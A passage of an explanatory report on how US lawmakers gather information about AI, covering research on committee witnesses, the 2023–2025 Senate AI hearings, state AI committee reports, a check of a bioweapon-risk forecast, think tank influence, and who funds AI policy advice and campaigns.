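House committees also hear far fewer witnesses than they used to. They heard 29,665 in the Congress that began in 1977 and roughly a fifth as many in recent Congresses, though the records for the last two years are incomplete. The chair has the final say over most invitations, but since 1970 chamber rules have let the minority party call its own witnesses on at least one day of each hearing. Because committees hear fewer witnesses, each of the chair's choices matters more.

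### How much of the testimony can be checked

Ban and colleagues also compared how much "analytical" information different kinds of witnesses give committees. They defined this as claims that evidence could show to be false, as opposed to anecdotes, personal experience and opinions. Using House transcripts from 1997 to 2016, they counted how often each witness used any of 134 word stems, such as "data", "estim" and "percent", and divided by the total number of words. Federal officials and researchers scored highest, while private citizens and religious groups scored lowest.

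The gap was small, with officials using about 32 more of the listed words than private citizens in a typical testimony of 1,923 words. The measure is also rough. When two students judged which of two passages sounded more analytical, their judgments correlated with the word counts at 0.6. A witness's question asking a member to clarify what "higher costs" meant was one of the highest-scoring statements in the collection because it repeated two words on the list.

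The list includes "risk", "predict" and "probabl" too, so a witness who forecast a catastrophe from AI would score well whether the forecast was careful or absurd. Testimony can also be full of checkable claims that are false.

In the working paper *Bureaucrats in Congress*, Ban, Park and You built a better measure of checkable information. They paid online workers to make 43,000 comparisons between pairs of statements and trained software on the answers. On statements it had not seen before, the software's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the human judgments. On this scale, which runs from 0 to 100, officials in the main analysis of legislative hearings averaged 34.5 and all other witnesses averaged 37.9, whereas the word list had put officials higher. Officials talked for longer, and longer testimony tended to score lower, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, the claim that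 officials give committees the most checkable information now looks much less secure.

In *Hearings on the Hill*, Ban and colleagues also report that witnesses give more analytical testimony when more members attend and speak, and less when the committee is more polarised. In recent House hearings on climate change, the types of witness who gave the most analytical testimony also cited the most research, so members who wanted to learn about climate change would have done well to listen to them.

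### How the guest list changes

Some hearings are about a particular bill, while others explore a subject before anyone has committed to a bill. Ban and colleagues compared about 31,000 legislative hearings in the House, allowing for differences between committees, issues and periods. They also compared years when the president's party controlled the House with years when the other party did.

| Type of witness | Average share of a hearing | Change when the hearing is about a bill (percentage points) | Change under divided government (percentage points) |
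|---|---|---|---|
| Federal officials | 34.8% | −7.6 | −2.6 |
| Think tanks and universities | 9.3% | −1.9 | +2.2 |
| State and local government | 8.5% | −1.2 | No clear change |
| Corporations | 8.1% | −1.6 | No clear change |
| Membership associations | 7.8% | +3.1 | No clear change |
| Congress itself | 7.7% | +6.2 | +1.0 |
| Trade associations | 5.7% | +1.9 | No clear change |
| Labour unions | 2.2% | +0.6 | −0.4 |

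Hearings about a bill had two more witnesses on average than other hearings and drew them from a wider range of types. The figures fit the idea that committees learn first and build a case later, but some of the change in witness shares is probably arithmetic. When more people from Congress testify about a bill, everyone else's share falls even if the chair invites as many officials and professors as before.

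The idea is still plausible, and it implies that members are most open to evidence about a technology when committees are hearing relatively more from the companies that make it.

#### Party control

Under divided government, committees invited fewer federal officials and replaced them with researchers and people from Congress itself, mainly on issues that the president had stressed in State of the Union speeches. The House majority seems to have kept out people who would speak for a president of the other party. In a summary of their book *How Congress Gathers Information*, Ban, Park and You (2025) describe the result as a politicised flow of information that can "both illuminate and distort" policymaking.

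Which party controlled the House mattered less. Democratic majorities invited slightly more witnesses from unions and fewer from trade associations, with no clear difference in how many officials or researchers they called. Ban and colleagues did not test whether large majorities choose different witnesses from narrow ones, but they accounted for how far a committee's median member stood from the House median. Committees further from the House median heard from more trade associations and fewer individual companies.

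Officials who are invited may also give less useful testimony. Under divided government, their testimony scored about 3% lower on the newer measure in legislative hearings and about 5% lower in oversight hearings, where committees examine agencies' work. Other witnesses' scores fell by much less, and in legislative hearings the fall was too small to distinguish from chance. Political appointees scored no differently from career civil servants, which is surprising if loyalty to the president explains the drop.

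Ban and colleagues think that officials deliberately hold back information that could help the other party write laws. But officials also spoke more often under divided government, so a simpler explanation is possible. Members of the opposing party may ask more hostile questions, and the answers may contain fewer facts. The evidence is also thinner than the number of witnesses suggests, because the main analysis covers 1997 to 2012, when control of the House changed only twice under a sitting president, in 2007 and 2011.

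These effects are modest, but they matter for AI because the federal government's testers of advanced models work in the Commerce Department. When the House and the president belong to different parties, committees will probably hear from these testers a little less often and learn a little less when they testify.

#### After OTA closed

Ban and colleagues used the closure of OTA in 1995 to test what happens when Congress loses in-house expertise. The House committees on science and on energy and commerce had requested far more OTA reports than other committees. If the closure affected whom committees invited to testify, these two committees' invitations should have changed more. Comparing committees this way controls for changes that affected them all equally, such as that year's cuts in committee staff.

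Before the closure, researchers made up about 7% of witnesses. In the next Congress, their share in the two committees fell by 4.6 percentage points relative to other committees. The relative decline was 1.7 points in the following Congress and 3.7 in the one that began in 1999. Finding the right scientist takes time and knowledge, and the committees had lost both OTA's staff, who had helped them sort through competing experts, and many of their own aides.

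This evidence is only suggestive, because just two committees used OTA heavily. Every House committee also got a new Republican chair in 1995, and the chairs of these two may have been less interested in academic witnesses than the others were. If Ban and colleagues are right, though, an expert agency inside Congress leads members to hear more from outside experts, so rebuilding one would benefit hearings beyond the reports it produced.

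### Members who play to the audience

Members of Congress also use hearings to send political messages. In *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021), Ju Yeon Park, one of the three political scientists behind the witness data, used human comparisons and trained software to give members' statements a "grandstanding" score based on how strongly they conveyed a political message. Ban and colleagues explain that low-scoring statements mostly dealt with procedure or asked for information.

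Park found that members grandstanded more when they had little power over legislation, such as members of the minority party under unified government. This makes sense, since members who can't change a bill can still use a hearing to get a video clip. In later work on elections, Park found that voters rewarded members who grandstanded. Members therefore have a reason to make a fierce speech at an AI company's chief executive rather than ask a careful question about how the company tests its models.

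Other committee members can still learn from a hearing when the chair grandstands. *Bureaucrats in Congress* found that officials spoke slightly less often before chairs who grandstanded more, but their testimony was no less analytical.

Many members of Congress, like lawyers, ask questions they already know the answers to, so a request for information doesn't necessarily mean that a member is unsure. Park's score measures how members use their time in public, which reflects position and attention.

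### The AI hearings of 2023 to 2025

Ban and colleagues' data stop in 2018, four years before ChatGPT made AI a regular subject of hearings. Hiray, Liu and colleagues (2024) fill part of the gap with *CoCoHD*, a collection of records from 32,697 hearings held between 1997 and January 2024, but they note that Congress can take months or years to release a transcript. Studies of the AI hearings have therefore tended to look closely at a few of them.

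Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal held in 2023 and 2024. Their subjects included journalism, election deepfakes, rules for AI and the views of industry insiders. Leach reviewed 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses and sorted short passages into themes.

#### Who came

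Leach writes that witnesses "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", and at one point counts ten of sixteen participants as industry representatives. But the study lists 21 witnesses, of whom eight are labeled only "tech industry", including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Another three, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, are labeled as both industry and research. Two others, Helen Toner and William Saunders, had left OpenAI.

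Industry's share is therefore 38% or 62%, depending on which witnesses are counted as industry. The higher figure is misleading because the subcommittee invited Toner and Saunders to criticise the companies from experience. Three other witnesses came from news publishers and broadcasters, which had their own dispute with AI companies over the use of their articles.

Even on the strict count, industry was much better represented than usual. Corporations supplied about 9% of witnesses in the six decades Ban and colleagues studied. Federal officials supplied a quarter, so about five of the 21 witnesses at the six AI hearings would normally have been federal officials, but none were. The only government witness was New Hampshire's secretary of state, who spoke about elections.

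In 2023 few federal officials knew as much about the newest models as the people building them, so the choice of witnesses made some sense. But it left senators without a source of technical information that was independent of the companies and had no public position to defend. A member who doubted an OpenAI witness could ask a professor, though professors who study the largest models often have to rely on what companies disclose.

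#### What Leach found

Leach identifies three ideas that companies put forward and senators repeated: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must lead so that American values prevail. Altman told senators that AI might one day help with climate change and cancer, but that current systems could not. Two months later Blumenthal spoke of "enormously productive uses", giving curing cancer and helping to stop climate change as examples. He left out Altman's qualification, just as a newspaper had left out OTA's when it summarised the agency's report on missile defence.

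Blumenthal said of a proposed pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach reads this as evidence that the industry's logic had limited what Blumenthal was willing to consider. It could equally be an experienced politician's correct forecast of what companies and Congress would do, even if he wanted a pause himself.

Leach also concludes, too harshly, that Altman and Blumenthal were unwilling to consider rules that would slow AI development or limit the companies' power. In May 2023 Altman suggested a federal agency that would license the most capable models. In September, Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley published a framework for a law that included a licensing system run by an independent body. Licences can be weak and can protect established companies from new rivals, but they limit what a company may build or release.

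#### What the study can't prove

Leach openly treats "AI" as largely a marketing term and describes the models as machines that copy patterns without learning or understanding anything. Leach also regards talk of future abilities as hype that distracts from present harms, such as discrimination and energy use. These premises explain the "(Mis)" in the study's title, because if the companies' claims are hype, a senator who repeats one has absorbed a misunderstanding.

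Some of Leach's premises have held up poorly. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which is difficult to do by copying. A senator in 2023 who expected AI to make discoveries within a few years was closer to the truth than one who thought it never would. Leach's complaint about missing evidence is fairer. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told senators that building general AI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, more than 200 times the value of the US stock market, and did not explain at the hearing where the number came from.

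The study's method also has limits that don't depend on its premises. Leach looked for shared ideas, especially ones that served the industry, and quoted representative examples without counting how often each idea came up or was challenged. Bengio and Russell had both signed a public call for a six-month pause, so senators did hear from people who thought companies could and should slow down.

A thematic reading also can't show who influenced whom. As examples of inevitability, Leach quotes William Dally of the chip company NVIDIA, who said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and then Senator Cory Booker, who used the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing, in May 2023, and Dally did not testify until the third, in September. Booker may have picked up the idea from industry elsewhere, or equally from the news, his staff or common speech. To show that testimony changed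 senators' views, a researcher would need to know what the senators thought before they heard it.

Industry was still well represented after Republicans took control of the Senate in 2025. That May, the Senate commerce committee held a hearing on winning the AI race with four witnesses: Altman, Smith, and the heads of AMD, which designs chips, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Altman now said that requiring government approval before companies released powerful models would be disastrous. A senator who had adopted his 2023 view of licensing would have been relying on a position that Altman dropped in less than two years.

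### What state committees wrote down

State legislatures and governors have set up their own committees to study AI. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found such committees in 31 states and analysed the reports that 18 of them had published. They listed every risk each report mentioned, however briefly, and compared the results with 65 documents in the AI Risk Repository, a collection of research that classifies the dangers of AI.

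Discrimination came up about equally often in the state reports (61%) and the research documents (63%). Warnings about cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appeared in 57% of the research documents. For the state reports, the article's text gives 13%, but its table gives 16%. The table must be closer, because 3 of 18 reports is 16.7% and 2 of 18 is 11%. No state report mentioned the danger of AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, which appeared in 48% of the research documents.

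Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. The repository includes documents because they set out the risks of AI, while a state committee may have had only a few pages to cover everything from chatbots to farming. That doesn't fully explain why the state reports mentioned some risks less often, because they mentioned others more often. Half of them discussed AI that works worse for some groups of people than for others, compared with 17% of the research documents, and half discussed the difficulty of understanding how a system reaches its answers, compared with 33%.

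A better explanation is that state committees wrote about what states do. States run schools, hire staff and pay benefits, and ten of the 18 reports aimed partly to improve government services with AI. Defence against biological weapons is mainly a federal job. Most of the reports date from 2023 and 2024, and Vermont's is from 2020, so they can't show how state officials reacted to the warnings of 2026.

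The reports also discussed benefits more thoroughly than risks. Migineishvili and colleagues gave each report up to two points for how thoroughly it discussed the benefits of AI in a given area, and up to two for the risks. For government services, the 18 reports scored 30 of a possible 36 points on benefits and 21 on risks. For health, they scored 23 and 17. None mentioned any risk from AI in agriculture.

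As in the Senate, industry was prominent among the people New Jersey's committee consulted. Of its 35 outside contributors, 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. This mix may have influenced what the committee wrote, though a committee that wanted to promote AI in its state would have invited companies anyway.

The reports are poor evidence of what state lawmakers believed. Some of the committees belonged to governors rather than legislatures, and the reports were public documents that members had to agree on. A legislator who privately feared engineered pandemics might have seen no reason to raise them in a report about the state's use of chatbots. But the counts show that a legislator who relied on these reports would have read almost nothing about the most severe dangers researchers discuss.

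### Testing one forecast

US senators did hear about such a danger on 25 July 2023, at the second of the six hearings, when Dario Amodei warned Blumenthal's subcommittee about biological weapons. His forecast is unusually easy to test because it included a date.

Amodei testified that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people can't get from textbooks or a search engine, which helps protect everyone. Anthropic had spent six months studying the problem with biosecurity specialists and found that the AI tools of the time could supply some of this knowledge, though incompletely and unreliably. If progress continued, Amodei saw a "substantial risk" that AI would be able to supply all of it within two to three years. Many more people could then carry out a large attack unless companies and governments put safeguards in place.

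The two-to-three-year period ran from July 2025 to July 2026, and the best experiment on the subject took place at its start. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to carry out a set of tasks related to making viruses. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it.

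This appears to count against the forecast, but the trial had too few successes in either group to rule out a large effect. A standard 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI help ranges from cutting the success rate by more than three-quarters to nearly tripling it. The group with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks, though not by enough to exclude chance. Average novices may also be the wrong people to study, because if thousands of people tried, the danger would come from the few most capable and persistent.

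The models in the trial were also a year older than those at the end of Amodei's period. For the later models, the main evidence comes from Anthropic, which sets thresholds for how much its models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025 it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats Opus 5.5 as having reached the threshold for existing kinds of weapon. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5.2 not to have crossed the higher threshold for new kinds of weapon. He agrees, but doubts that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability.

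Anthropic's classifications fit the forecast fairly well, but the same company made both. A company has some reason not to announce that its product could help a terrorist, since the announcement brings costly safeguards and bad publicity, but it may also gain from looking responsible. More importantly, Amodei had warned about models that supply every missing step, and a model can give dangerous help without doing so.

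The forecast has therefore held up better than the trial alone would suggest, though nobody has shown that it came fully true. The absence of an attack would not refute it, because Amodei's warning assumed that nobody would add safeguards, and companies have added them. Senators could reasonably have left the hearing thinking that AI might well give serious help to would-be attackers by 2026, and the evidence since then mostly supports that view. The belief that any amateur with a chatbot would be able to make a plague by then goes well beyond what Amodei said, and the trial counts heavily against it.

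Anthropic's study was the main evidence for the forecast, and senators at the time had to take its results largely on trust. A company's warning about its own product deserves some weight, but the forecast was still one company's judgement, even after later briefings repeated it.

The transcript also does not show what any senator concluded. Blumenthal's remark tracing his proposals to witnesses' comments is good evidence that he had listened, but he could have taken the idea of a licence from Altman without believing the dates Amodei gave. To find out whether the hearing changed his mind, somebody would have had to ask him before and after it on 25 July how likely he thought a large biological attack was.

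## How think tanks supply and shape lawmakers' information

Testimony is a small part of what reaches a congressional office. Aides also read briefings, take calls and meet visitors, and much of this comes from think tanks. Rich (2004), in *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise*, defines a think tank as an independent nonprofit organisation that relies on expertise and ideas to win support and influence policy. By that definition, the United States had fewer than 70 think tanks in 1970 and more than 300 by the end of the century. More than half of the new ones had an identifiable ideology, usually a conservative one.

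### What a think tank offers a busy office

Unlike Congress's support agencies, a think tank picks its own questions and can tell a member which bill to support. The political scientist E. J. Fagan told Grossmann (2024), in *How think tanks drive polarization and policy*, that partisan think tanks believe they gain the most influence by acting like "surrogate staff" for policymakers. These think tanks draft proposals, find arguments and witnesses, and employ people who later take jobs in government.

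Fagan's main example is the health insurance law that President Obama signed in 2010. In the late 1980s the conservative Heritage Foundation wanted an alternative to government insurance, and a consultant it hired designed a plan that required everyone to buy insurance and insurers to accept everyone. A Republican senator introduced a version of it in the 1990s. The Center for American Progress, founded in 2003 as a Democratic answer to Heritage, later helped adapt the same framework so that Democrats would support it. When Democrats lost a crucial Senate seat in early 2010, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, which is also close to the Democrats, wrote a memo with 13 steps for passing the law anyway. That center's experts had recently worked at Congress's own support agencies.

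Heritage opposed the law that its idea had made possible, so supplying an idea gives a think tank little control over what politicians do with it. Fagan also thinks think tanks rarely decide which problems Congress takes up, and instead prepare solutions and wait for a suitable problem. If attention to a long-range technology risk stays flat for years and then jumps, members who need a bill will probably use one that somebody has already written.

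Paul Weyrich and his friend Edwin Feulner set up the Heritage Foundation in 1973 to inform members of Congress before they voted, which OTA was often too slow to do. Two years earlier, Weyrich, a Republican Senate aide, had received a careful analysis of federal support for supersonic airliners from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), days after the Senate had voted on the subject. According to *Policy Influence* (Rich, 2009), AEI had deliberately held the analysis back so as not to affect the vote. As a nonprofit, AEI could not take part in politics, and Congress had recently investigated its president's role in a presidential campaign.

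Think tanks don't represent voters, so their influence depends on lawmakers believing their research. Rich interviewed 135 people at think tanks and at the organisations that use or fund them, and concluded that the known ideology of many newer think tanks had damaged the credibility of experts in general.

### When the estimates disagree

*Information Wars* (Fagan 2020) measured the partisan bias in think tanks' estimates by comparing them with nonpartisan estimates of the same policies. It covered two Republican think tanks, Heritage and AEI, and two Democratic centres.

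In 2013 the Senate passed a bill that would have given legal status to about 11 million immigrants and changed the rules for new ones. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what bills cost, expected it to cut the federal deficit by $197 billion over ten years. The Heritage Foundation estimated that legal status alone would cost $5.3 trillion over fifty years. It added up federal, state and local spending on these immigrants ($9.4 trillion), then subtracted the taxes they would pay ($3.1 trillion) and what they would cost under existing law ($1 trillion). The $5.3 trillion averages $106 billion a year, but journalists reported the total as if it were comparable with CBO's figure.

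The Center for American Progress leaned the other way. In its most optimistic scenario, legal status alone would make the economy 3.2% larger after ten years. CBO expected the entire bill to make it 3.3% larger, mostly because of new immigrants. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities explained CBO's estimate and made none of its own.

Something similar happened with the 2017 tax cuts. In four nonpartisan forecasts, the cuts raised national income in 2027 by 0.4% to 0.85%. Heritage predicted a 2.2% increase in the long run, with most of it coming within ten years, while the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities averaged the four nonpartisan forecasts.

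Heritage's estimates fell to the right of the nonpartisan ones in all five of Fagan's cases. The Center for American Progress leaned left less consistently, and one of its estimates fell to the right. Fagan warns that five cases are few and may be atypical, since think tanks that agree with CBO have less reason to publish their own estimates. Still, a think tank's party label was a poor guide to how far its estimates leaned, because each side had one think tank that mostly accepted the nonpartisan numbers.

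Albert (2025) expects policymaking to become more one-sided and worse informed when politicians repeatedly turn to the same research organisations as trusted allies. That seems right when an organisation produces its own slanted estimates, but one that clearly explains CBO's figures to a member who would never have read them is doing something useful.

### Whether think tanks drove the parties apart

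Trusting a slanted estimate should move members away from the centre. Fagan looked for this effect in Congress as a whole between 1973 and 2016. He measured polarisation as the gap between the average Democrat's and the average Republican's voting record. The gap was below 0.6 on the standard scale until 1978 and reached 0.85 in the Congress that ended in 2016.

Fagan compared this with records of the think tanks' testimony, news coverage and revenue. Researchers from the four think tanks testified 856 times over the period. Four news organisations, including the *New York Times* and the Associated Press, mentioned them in 20,635 stories from 1977 onwards. Fagan could piece together revenue back to the 1970s only for Heritage.

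The correlation between polarisation and Heritage's revenue was 0.98, but this means little because any two things that grow steadily for forty years will be closely correlated. Fagan therefore removed the trend from each series and checked whether the remaining ups and downs matched.

| Think tank activity | Share of the ups and downs in polarisation it accounts for in the same Congress | Share it accounts for in the next Congress |
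|---|---|---|
| Heritage's revenue | 37% | 29% |
| Testimony per hearing | 1% (no clear link) | 21% |
| Press mentions | No clear link | No clear link |

Polarisation in one Congress accounted for only 13% of the changes in Heritage's revenue in the next Congress, which could be due to chance. So think tank activity tended to come before polarisation, as we would expect if think tanks helped push the parties apart.

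The timing is weak evidence of causation, though. The data cover only 22 Congresses, so the difference between 29% and 13% could be luck. The 856 appearances come to about 39 per Congress, too few to have persuaded many members directly, so testimony is at best a sign of wider access. The 1994 election is also an obvious common cause. It brought in a Republican majority that called Heritage and AEI researchers to support its programme, and it would probably have widened the gap in voting even without their testimony.

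The rival explanation is that polarised parties wanted partisan advice and the think tanks grew to meet the demand. One of Fagan's own checks fits this rather well. Testimony from Harvard, Stanford and Yale fell from 0.07 witnesses per hearing to 0.03 over the period, and testimony from the nonpartisan Brookings Institution stayed flat. Congress was calling fewer professors and more allies, as a party that had already made up its mind would do. We would expect testimony from all these institutions to rise if Congress had simply needed more outside help after the staff cuts of 1995.

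Fagan also compared 20 policy subjects. For each, he divided its share of the think tanks' testimony by its share of all hearings, to adjust for how often Congress discussed it. The parties disagreed more on subjects where this ratio was higher, and the ratio accounted for about a quarter of the differences in party disagreement across subjects. Combining testimony with the think tanks' reports, lobbying records and mentions in Congress raised this to half.

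Fagan has read the link between think tanks and polarisation in both directions. In the dissertation, Fagan treats think tanks as a cause of division. In a short LegBranch post, *A polarized Congress relies more on party-aligned think tanks*, Fagan writes that committees become more likely to call think tank witnesses as issues become more polarised. In *Elite Polarization and Partisan Think Tanks*, Fagan (2022) concludes that the link is so close that think tanks are probably a mechanism through which other forces divide Congress. This is the most believable account because a donor or party faction that wants to move Congress needs somebody to write the bills.

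Nonpartisan information still dominates on science and communication, as it does on transport and farming. Labour and energy divide the parties more. An argument about AI can shift from science to jobs or power stations, where partisan think tanks would have much more to say.

### Speeches and witness chairs

Lerner (2017), in *Using Ideas As My Maps*, studied which of 133 think tanks lawmakers mentioned on the floor and which ones committees invited to testify. Think tanks can't endorse candidates, so Lerner inferred each one's ideology from the campaign donations of its board members, about 65% of whom appeared in the records. The scores had a correlation of 0.82 with an older measure.

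Members of Congress cited more extreme think tanks more often in speeches, while committees more often called witnesses from moderate ones. Lerner's explanation is that citing a think tank is an easy way for speakers to show which side they are on, whereas an invitation to testify requires some expertise. Think tanks with more former federal employees were cited and called to testify more often, perhaps because those employees knew whom to contact, or because prominent think tanks find it easier to hire them. The data end in 2005 and cover only think tanks that were already prominent enough to appear in an earlier study.

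Rich (2001), in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress and the News Media*, found a similar division among 66 think tanks between 1991 and 1995. Congressional staff and journalists slightly favoured think tanks known for credibility when they wanted guidance. They used more ideological ones to build support for an idea, in staged hearings or on editorial pages.

### What each party reads

*Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) traced the scientific papers cited in 49,345 congressional committee documents and 191,118 documents from 121 ideological think tanks. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled committees. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as those from right-leaning ones. When a committee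 passed from Republican to Democratic control, it cited an average of 196 more papers over the next two years.

The two parties also cited mostly different papers, with only 5 to 6% cited by both sides, about half the share one would expect if party made no difference. Most papers were cited only once and so could not be shared, but the gap remains without them. Among papers that committee documents cited at least twice, 31% were cited under both parties, against an expected 59%. Two minimum-wage reports, one from a left-leaning think tank and one from a right-leaning one, cited 62 papers between them and had one in common. The left-leaning think tank's report mostly cited work on who gains from a higher minimum wage, and the other mostly cited work on jobs lost.

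The researchers also surveyed about 3,500 people who work in and around government, such as congressional aides, officials and lobbyists. Among Democrats, 96% trusted scientists at least partly to produce accurate and unbiased knowledge, compared with 64% of Republicans. Only 44% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans trusted them completely.

The data do not show that Republicans ignore evidence. Republicans may rely on kinds of evidence that the data miss, although a first check of witness lists did not show Republican committees calling more witnesses from outside research. Scientists are mostly Democrats and may study the questions that interest Democrats. Many of the committee documents are also hearing transcripts and witnesses' written statements, so a chair who invites more professors will get more citations even without reading any of the papers.

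In *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026) followed citations between policy documents, using about two million of them from 1998 to 2021. When government bodies cited policy work that drew on science, they cited think tanks more than any other source. Committees cited left-leaning think tanks more under Democratic control and right-leaning ones more under Republican control.

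Left-leaning think tanks were more insular than right-leaning ones. They cited one another about ten times as often as they cited the right, while right-leaning think tanks cited one another a little more than twice as often as they cited the left. The left also became more insular over the period, while the right did not. So a Republican lawmaker who reads only friendly think tanks will see less science, and a Democrat who does the same will see more science but hardly any of the right's arguments about it. Reports that cited scientific research were less segregated by ideology, but adding citations wouldn't necessarily bring the sides together, because less partisan authors may be more likely to cite science.

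Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, studied the papers that both sides cite. These tended to be older, more influential among scientists and less likely to be preprints (papers released before peer review). Economics had about half as many such papers as one would expect if party made no difference, and computer science had only 20 to 25% as many.

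That is a bad sign for AI, because most AI research is computer science, and much of the important work is new and available only as preprints. But the data end at the start of 2021, before Congress paid much attention to AI, so the current argument over AI can't have caused the split over computer science.

### Who pays for advice about AI

Most of the best-known institutes that advise Congress on AI are nonpartisan, but many depend on the same few donors. The largest philanthropic funder of work on AI's long-range risks is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It started Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2019 with $55 million. In 2023, it gave more than $15 million to RAND, a large research institute with roots in military planning, for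 work on AI and biological threats, according to Politico.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies and covers their salaries. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for Horizon's first group of fellows. In an office where one aide covers technology along with several other subjects, a fellow who knows about AI may write most of what the member reads about it.

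AI companies also fund congressional fellows and think tanks. Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through a programme run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Large technology companies have given money to Brookings and other general think tanks that publish on AI. Some institutes, such as the Center for a New American Security, have taken money from both Open Philanthropy and the companies.

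Critics say Open Philanthropy has steered Congress towards speculative catastrophes instead of the harms AI already causes, and towards rules that would suit the leading companies. They point out that Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and that Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president and now works there. Defenders reply that the foundation was worried about AI years before Anthropic existed, and that Moskovitz has moved his stake into a nonprofit. Horizon says its funders do not direct its fellows' work.

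The case against company-funded fellows is simpler, since the companies have a direct financial interest in the laws the fellows help write. Defenders of these fellowships can fairly say that Congress needs people who understand the technology but won't pay for them itself.

A funder who thinks AI is dangerous will give money to people who agree, and a company will support experts who like its products. A lawmaker's office will then hear one side even if everyone involved is sincere. Critics of both usually imagine the funder pressuring researchers, which may hardly ever happen.

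Members of Congress have no reliable way to find out who funds the think tanks that testify to them. Since 2011 the House has required witnesses to disclose recent money from foreign governments that relates to the hearing. Lytwynec, in *Foreign influence?*, found that about 17% of the disclosure forms filed from 2015 to 2018 were a version without the question about foreign money. Think tank witnesses made up 6% of those who testified to House committees between 2011 and 2018, but nearly a quarter of those at the foreign affairs committee. Even a complete form would not help much with AI, because the rule is about money from governments, and a witness whose institute depends on one private donor need not disclose it.

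### Money in elections

Since 2025, both sides have also paid for election campaigns. Leading the Future, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates, started in August 2025 with backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports a single, light set of national rules in place of separate state laws. The committee said it raised $125 million in 2025. Meta set up its own committees for state elections, and the *New York Times* reported in February 2026 that the company was preparing to spend $65 million.

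That same month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress lead it, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson. On these figures, funding against stricter rules was several times larger. The true totals are unknown because both camps have nonprofit arms that need not name their donors.

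Supporters of Leading the Future argue that fifty sets of state rules would slow American companies and help China. Its opponents think it is trying to frighten legislators out of regulating the industry at all. Public First's supporters say that someone has to counter the industry's spending, and that Anthropic would have to obey any rules it helps to pass. Critics suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Both groups took money from companies or company leaders who stand to gain a great deal, so neither can claim to be disinterested.

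Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a state AI safety law. Its early advertisements attacked Bores over past work at the data company Palantir and that company's contracts with immigration enforcement. The ads did not discuss AI or inform voters about the safety law, but they showed legislators considering similar bills that sponsoring one could make them a target.

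Campaign money like this can change members' positions quickly without changing their beliefs. But if the spending determines who wins, it will change the beliefs in Congress by replacing the members who hold them.

### How many sources is that?

An aide preparing a member for a vote on AI might collect a report from Georgetown's centre, a RAND paper, a memo from a fellow and an article by a former colleague of one of the authors. If the writers share a funder, read the same preprints and trust the same few researchers, their work is much closer to one source than to four, as was the testimony of the four witnesses who repeated a single report.

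There is a simple way to see how much closer. Suppose that a share s of each report's error is common to the whole group (measured as variance, the average squared error), and that the rest is the report's own. Averaging n reports shrinks the individual errors but leaves the common one untouched, so the group is worth

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

independent reports. If 80% of the error is common, five reports are worth about 1.2, and a thousand are worth no more than 1.25. If only 20% is common, five are worth about 2.8. One report from each of two unrelated groups, if each is as reliable as the others, is worth two, so the aide would do better to find a single good paper from outside the circle than a tenth from within it.

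Nobody knows the value of s for AI policy research. A shared funder raises it less than a shared source does, because two teams with the same donor can still run separate experiments. When the second document only restates the first, s is 1. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' average of four tax forecasts was accurate and fair, but it gave a lawmaker who had already seen the forecasts no reason to be more confident.

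An aide can partly judge a source's independence by checking whether it has ever published something its funder would have disliked. In January 2024, after taking Open Philanthropy's money, RAND reported that teams planning a mock biological attack produced no measurably better plans with the AI models of the day than with the internet alone. That report makes RAND's later warnings more believable. An institute that depends on AI companies could earn the same trust by recommending a rule those companies oppose. When groups whose funders want opposite things agree about a fact, their agreement is stronger evidence than repeated reports from one side.

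## What briefings change: experiments and campaign records

It takes an experiment to show whether information changes what lawmakers think or do. Hearing transcripts and citation counts cannot show this, because lawmakers choose whom to invite and what to cite. If researchers choose at random which lawmakers receive a briefing, the two groups will be alike on average, so a large difference between them afterwards probably comes from the briefing. Political scientists have run several such experiments on politicians, including one about AI.

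### Emails about AI

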